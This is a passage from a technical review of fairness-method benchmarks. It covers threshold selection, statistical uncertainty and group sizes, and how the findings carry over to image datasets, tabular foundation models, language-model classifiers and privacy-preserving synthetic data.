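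The same happened with medical survey data, where the forest's gap rose from 0.089 to 0.253 when thresholds were chosen on the training data but fell from 0.086 to 0.037 when they were chosen on held-out data. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorise less, thresholds chosen on held-out data improved parity less than those chosen on the training data in all four cases. One reason may be that holding data out leaves fewer records for training and for choosing thresholds.

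The results also changed between identical runs, even though Narla had fixed the random seed of every base model. The tool randomises some decisions between two thresholds, and Narla had not set the separate seed for that step. Setting it in all 22 places made two full runs match exactly. The paper gives no figures for how much the results had varied. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result is still one random draw, so averaging over many seeds would be more informative.

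Switching from the default threshold to thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy affected the results on farm business loans, where the groups are types of business. Gradient boosting had predicted that about 2% of borrowers would default. After the switch it predicted that 16–19% would, although only 5% actually did. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031, which counts as a failure, but the ratio of the rates for partnerships and corporations went from 0.653 to 1.042, which looks like a success. Both changes could result largely from predicting default far more often.

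This weakens Narla's other finding, that the thresholds widened the gap in three of the four pairs that started below 0.05. Two of the three are farm loan models, and the third is a consumer loan model whose gap rose from 0.018 to 0.019. Even with 5,000 borrowers in each income group, a gap between rates near 40% has a 95% interval of about ±0.02.

The eight evaluations come from seven sources, because two use the same law school data prepared differently. For example, one gives the model each applicant's race and the other does not. After the thresholds were applied, gradient boosting had a gap of 0.030 in one evaluation and 0.014 in the other.

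Narla's main table gives single figures without intervals, and the base models all used default settings. If the mathematics test set was a fifth of the 395 pupils, the same share as for COMPAS, it had 79 pupils, and the interval around a gap of 0.007 would be roughly ±0.2. Narla used the held-out thresholds only on the pupil and medical data, so the claim that every large-gap failure disappears combines two designs.

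### What an adequate comparison needs

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including training, tuning and the choice of thresholds, on many random splits to see how much a result depends on the split and on chance in training. However, the splits reuse the same people, such as the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit, so the spread between repeats can understate the uncertainty about a new population.

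A comparison also needs an interval for the difference between two methods measured on the same test set. Separate intervals for each method can overlap even when one method is reliably better, because each interval includes the error that both methods share.

The minimum group size should depend on the precision required. Narla's minimum of 30 removes the most absurd results, but a selection rate near 0.5 in a group of 30 still has an interval of ±0.18. In the census results, the ratio of selection rates for Pacific Islanders, a group of 33, rose from 0.72 to 1.03 after the intervention. If the selection rate for white people was 0.4 both times, that rise amounts to about four more people selected. Measuring a selection rate near 0.5 to within ±0.05 takes about 380 people, and measuring a true positive rate near 0.7 to the same precision takes about 320 truly positive people. Researchers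 should still publish the counts and rates of smaller groups, so that readers can see which groups have too little data to assess.

Researchers should choose thresholds, the strength of the fairness constraint and ordinary hyperparameters on data that is in neither the training set nor the test set. They should also choose the unconstrained model's thresholds for the same objective as the fairness method.

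Every method needs the same search budget, including the unconstrained model. Cruz and Hardt gave all methods equal budgets, but Islam, Pan and Foulds tried ten times as many settings for their fair networks as for the ordinary ones. Where equal budgets would take too much compute, researchers can plot each method's best validation result against the number of settings tried, which shows whether a method leads only because it had more attempts.

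## Do the findings hold beyond ordinary tables of data?

Almost all the evidence comes from classifiers trained from scratch on tables with one row per person. Researchers have also tested fairness methods on photographs and medical scans, on models pretrained to handle any table, on language models, and on synthetic training data that protects privacy. In nearly all of these settings, no method is best everywhere and a well-tuned ordinary model is hard to beat. Results on synthetic data give some support to the case for group thresholds, but the studies of images and pretrained models hardly test it. None of the studies below checks its results against a second, unbiased set of labels or counts the people whose decisions a fairness method changes, so those questions remain open outside tabular data.

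### Photographs and medical scans

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ten methods with ordinary training on ten sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. The sensitive attribute was age, sex, race or skin type. Across more than 7,000 training runs, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. This held both for new images from the same source and when a model trained on one collection of X-rays was tested on another. The result is weaker because four of the datasets have fewer than 500 images, so tests on them could easily miss a real improvement.

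The rule for choosing among trained models did affect the results. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. One model is right for 92% of A and 80% of B, and another for 90% of A and 86% of B. A rule that picks the highest overall accuracy selects the first model, with 90.8% against 89.6%, while a rule that picks the highest accuracy for the worse-off group selects the second. Zong and colleagues found that researchers often used different rules or didn't state one, so some published differences between methods may come from the rule rather than the methods.

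Tan and colleagues used this design in 2026 for NH-Fair, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Four contain pictures of people, two contain skin lesions and one contains birds. The tasks include telling whether a celebrity has wavy hair and whether a lesion is malignant. The team tested 13 methods and allowed each method 100 to 200 trial settings per dataset.

They count a method as harmful if any group does worse than under the unconstrained model, which here is the best-tuned ordinary network. They sorted the results into four categories by how each group's accuracy on test images changed (or, for skin lesions, its area under the ROC curve). The table shows the number of datasets in each category. OxonFair has results for only six datasets because it can't handle tasks with more than two classes.

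| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive learning (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MCDP penalty | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
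| Separate classifier for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| OxonFair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap regularisation | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair influential sampling | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Without random augmentation, the methods made both groups worse off in 39 of 83 cases and better off in 22. This is milder than the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues had found on images. The categories count any change, however small, so by chance a method with no effect would also appear to make both groups worse off in some cases and better off in about as many.

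Results on validation images could also be misleading. Deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data, improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets.

Random augmentation trains on rotated, shifted and otherwise distorted copies of the images. It isn't a fairness method and doesn't use the sensitive attribute. It improved results for both groups on every dataset, though overall accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. The gap between the groups' accuracy widened on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, for example, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% while the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they credit augmentation with consistent gains in parity.

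Fairness penalties worked much as they do on tables. On the CelebA photos, gap regularisation reduced the difference in selection rates between the groups from 32.8 to 24.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. MCDP, which penalises the largest local difference between the groups' score distributions, reduced the difference in selection rates to 6.9 points but lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

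Ordinary training choices could matter as much as a fairness penalty. On CelebA, changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates a network's weights during training, from SGD to Adam widened the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 7.9 points, while gap regularisation narrowed it by only 0.9 points. On UTKFace, the same switch narrowed the gap from 3.3 to 2.3 points. In 23 of 35 combinations of seven datasets and five measures, the choice among four optimizers changed the results more than batch size or network depth did. A study that uses only one optimizer can therefore favour the methods that work well with it.

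The results also depended on the dataset. In Waterbirds, the "groups" are birds photographed against land and birds photographed against water. Ten of the 13 methods were more accurate than ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with two on CelebA. Tan and colleagues warn that datasets like Waterbirds make unfairness look easier to fix than it is.

NH-Fair provides little evidence about group thresholds. OxonFair, which adjusts a finished model's decisions, cut the demographic parity gap on one skin-lesion dataset from 18.5 to 0.7 points. But NH-Fair reports only the area under the ROC curve for that dataset, so the accuracy of the new decisions is unknown.

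Tan and colleagues also tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on the same tasks without training them on the datasets. The model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, averaged 78.4% accuracy and a gap of 3.4 points across five datasets. The tuned ordinary networks, which are far smaller, averaged 79.9% with the same gap. Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Gemma 3 had a gap of 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters, 2.1 with 12 billion and 3.2 with 27 billion, while LLaVA had a gap of 3.9 points with 7 billion and 7.3 with 34 billion. These vision-language models are all well behind current ones, so the accuracy comparison is probably out of date.

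### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model needs no training for each new task. Its developers train it once on a huge number of tables, usually artificial ones generated from random networks of cause and effect. They hide some labels in each table, and the model learns to predict them from the other rows. A bank can then supply its labelled past loans, called the context, along with its new applicants, and the model returns predictions in a single pass without changing its parameters. TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT work this way, and their recent versions match or beat heavily tuned gradient boosting on many datasets.

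Many fairness methods don't fit this arrangement. The bank doesn't train the model, so it can't add a penalty during training. It can't use reweighing either, because current models don't accept weights on examples. The bank can still change the context or adjust the predictions, and the developer can change the original training.

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three ways of changing the context on three models and eight datasets, including the five census tasks, with five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. Choosing equal numbers of examples from each group barely improved parity. Training a second classifier to predict each person's group, then keeping only the examples whose group it could not predict confidently, worked better. On Adult, this cut TabPFN's demographic parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points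 and lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 82.1%. They attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the smaller context.

The correlation remover often made predictions less fair. On census income, it raised the demographic parity gap from 0.14 to 0.26. Kenfack and colleagues then used TabPFN to predict people's sensitive attribute from the transformed features. Its accuracy was 100%, compared with 77% on the original features.

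The method shifts every feature by an amount that depends on the person's group, and these shifts can reveal the group. For example, if it adds 0.3 to every man's age and subtracts 0.4 from every woman's, the digits after the decimal point identify the group exactly. A linear model can't detect this pattern, but a more flexible one can. When Kenfack and colleagues transformed only the context, not the new people's features, TabPFN's accuracy at guessing the attribute fell to 54%, and its income predictions became fairer than with no intervention. This version also doesn't require knowing each new person's group. The problem extends beyond foundation models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports that the correlation remover severely worsened the fairness of XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, on census income data.

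*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tests whether pretraining on cause and effect makes a model less dependent on biased patterns in real data. It compares TabPFN and a fine-tuned version of it with logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on four datasets.

One test added an invented feature that was correlated with the label in the training data, with the correlation reversed in the test data. TabPFN was clearly the most accurate model on the heart disease data, with 0.87 against 0.68 for the random forest. It was no better than the others on Adult, and on the law school data its accuracy fell to 0.21, against 0.56 for the random forest. The heart disease result needs caution because the paper lists 303 patients but describes training subsets of 500.

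In another test, they removed 70% of the people in selected subgroups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in Adult. The resulting demographic parity gaps on Adult were:

| Model | Unbiased sample | Biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.21 |

TabPFN's gap grew about as much as the other models', so its pretraining didn't appear to limit the increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretraining can't make up for people missing from the data.

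A developer can also build parity into the original training, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) describes. For each artificial table, the training program picks a random column, divides its values into groups and treats it as the sensitive attribute. One output of the model predicts the label and another predicts the attribute. Gradient reversal, as in adversarial debiasing, pushes the shared part of the model to discard information about the attribute. A bank that later uses the model only has to mark the sensitive column in the model's context and doesn't need to know new applicants' groups.

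The tests covered 120 census tasks (five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states) and 12 tasks from other sources. On the census tasks, parity violations were 32–75% smaller than with TabPFNv2.5, and accuracy was 2–11% lower, depending on the fairness weight. Part of that loss probably comes from the researchers' use of a stripped-down version of TabPFN rather than from reducing parity violations.

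They also compared the model with exponentiated gradient on census income data from Alabama. The two methods achieved about equally good trade-offs with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. With age, exponentiated gradient did better on equal opportunity and equalized odds. On the 12 other tasks, exponentiated gradient reduced XGBoost's area under the ROC curve from 0.803 to about 0.70, while the foundation model with a mild fairness weight stayed at 0.803. Some of this drop occurs because exponentiated gradient returns decisions instead of scores, as in the census comparison by Defrance and colleagues.

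Neither study sets group thresholds on the foundation model's scores. TabPFN is among the most accurate models for tables, so adding this comparison could change the ranking.

### Language models as classifiers

A general language model can also classify people from a table if a program first turns each row into text, such as "age is 39, education is a bachelor's degree". *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with conventional methods on six tasks: Adult and COMPAS, each with sex or race as the protected attribute, and data on 30,000 credit card customers, with sex or age as the protected attribute.

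The conventional side had eight methods, including adversarial debiasing and MirrorFair, each with four base models. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt contained 16 labelled examples. Eight prompting strategies chose or altered these examples. One took all of them from the disadvantaged group, another flipped some of their labels, and several searched for sets that gave both accurate and fair predictions. These are the averages over the eight methods on each side for three of the tasks:

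| Task | Conventional: accuracy | Conventional: demographic parity gap | Prompting: accuracy | Prompting: demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.785 | 0.154 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.640 | 0.116 | 0.590 | 0.389 |
| Credit cards, sex | 0.810 | 0.012 | 0.669 | 0.037 |

Across all six tasks, the conventional methods had 11% higher accuracy and a 48% smaller demographic parity gap. On the credit card data, prompting was less accurate than predicting that nobody defaults, which is right for about 78% of the customers.

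An average over eight strategies includes some that no developer would choose, so comparing the best ones is more useful. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the prompting strategy with the smallest demographic parity gap had an accuracy of 0.817 and a gap of 0.088. Adversarial debiasing had a higher accuracy (0.841) and a smaller demographic parity gap (0.048), but a much larger gap in true positive rates (0.218 against 0.028).

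The overall result was the same when Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with stronger language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking). The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer language models have come out since.

Earlier studies had reported good results for prompting, and Li and colleagues traced part of this to the studies' use of test sets with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. On the Adult dataset, the average demographic parity gap by sex was 0.074 on a balanced test set of 512 people and 0.162 on a random one. The gap by race was 0.057 on the balanced set and 0.115 on the random one.

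Selection rates depend on a group's base rate as well as the classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both men and women. With the Adult dataset's real base rates of 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women, it selects 38.6% of men and 26.6% of women, a gap of 12 points. The same classifier has no gap in a balanced test set, where both base rates are 0.5.

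Balancing shouldn't affect equalized odds in the same way, because true and false positive rates don't depend on the base rate. With sex, the average gap in error rates was almost the same on both test sets (0.078 and 0.081). With race, it rose from 0.073 on the balanced set to 0.116 on the random set. Chance may explain much of that rise, since a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about a dozen non-white people with high incomes, compared with 128 in the balanced set.

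Prompting is also at a disadvantage because the model sees only 16 examples, while conventional methods learn from the whole training set. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on all the training data, in some runs after altering the data with a pre-processing method. Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. It significantly outperformed conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness.

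Fine-tuning did better on Adult than this tally suggests. After one pre-processing method, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.867 and a demographic parity gap of 0.133 between men and women. The conventional method with the same gap had an accuracy of 0.845. But the four conventional base models didn't include gradient boosting, so some of the difference may come from the learning algorithm, as in the comparisons that Cruz and Hardt criticised. The language models may also have seen these public datasets during their original training, which Li and colleagues acknowledge would give the models an advantage.

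### Privately generated training data

A hospital or bank that can't share its records can publish synthetic ones instead. With differential privacy, changing any one person's record multiplies the probability of any given output by at most e^ε. That factor is 1.05 at ε = 0.05, which is strong protection, but about 22,000 at ε = 10, which guarantees very little. *Where to Intervene?* centres on a generator called AIM, which counts how often combinations of values occur in a few columns at a time, adds random noise to the counts and samples synthetic records that fit the noisy counts.

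The benchmark applied eight fairness methods from all three families to models trained on synthetic data, then tested the models on real data. It covered Adult, COMPAS, census income in Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias, using three base models, 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20, and 20 random seeds. The next table compares each method with a model trained on the same synthetic data without a fairness method, using 20,998 pairs of results.

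| Measure | Average change in gap | Pairs in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.088 | 74% |
| True positive rate | −0.119 | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | +0.020 | 40% |

Methods that narrowed the gaps they target tended to widen the gap in accuracy, which none of them aims to close. On real tabular data, methods also have unpredictable effects on the measures they don't target.

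To compare the three stages, the researchers combined accuracy (or F1 score) and parity into a distance from a perfect, fully fair model. The two better post-processing methods, reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing, came closer than pre-processing in 73% of cases and closer than in-processing in 79%. Their average lead over pre-processing was 0.020, which is about the effect of narrowing a parity gap from 0.15 to 0.10 at an accuracy of 0.80. The reported p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶, but they are calculated as if more than 11,000 comparisons from only four datasets were independent, so they provide little evidence about whether the ranking would hold on another dataset.

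Other patterns reappeared. Learned fair representations nearly closed the gaps but lost much of the accuracy, and on COMPAS they sometimes left only one label in the training data. The disparate impact remover and grid search had little effect. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of the model without a fairness method but reduced the gaps less than post-processing did, and tuning its settings didn't change this.

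The choice of synthetic data generator limited what any fairness method could achieve. With an alternative generator called MST, models stayed far less accurate than those trained on real data, even at the weakest privacy settings. A developer who has to use synthetic data should therefore check the generator before comparing fairness methods. Some developers can't use the leading post-processing methods because they don't know which group new people belong to. Among the pre-processing methods open to them, reweighing reduced the selection-rate gap most consistently, with a measurable loss of accuracy.
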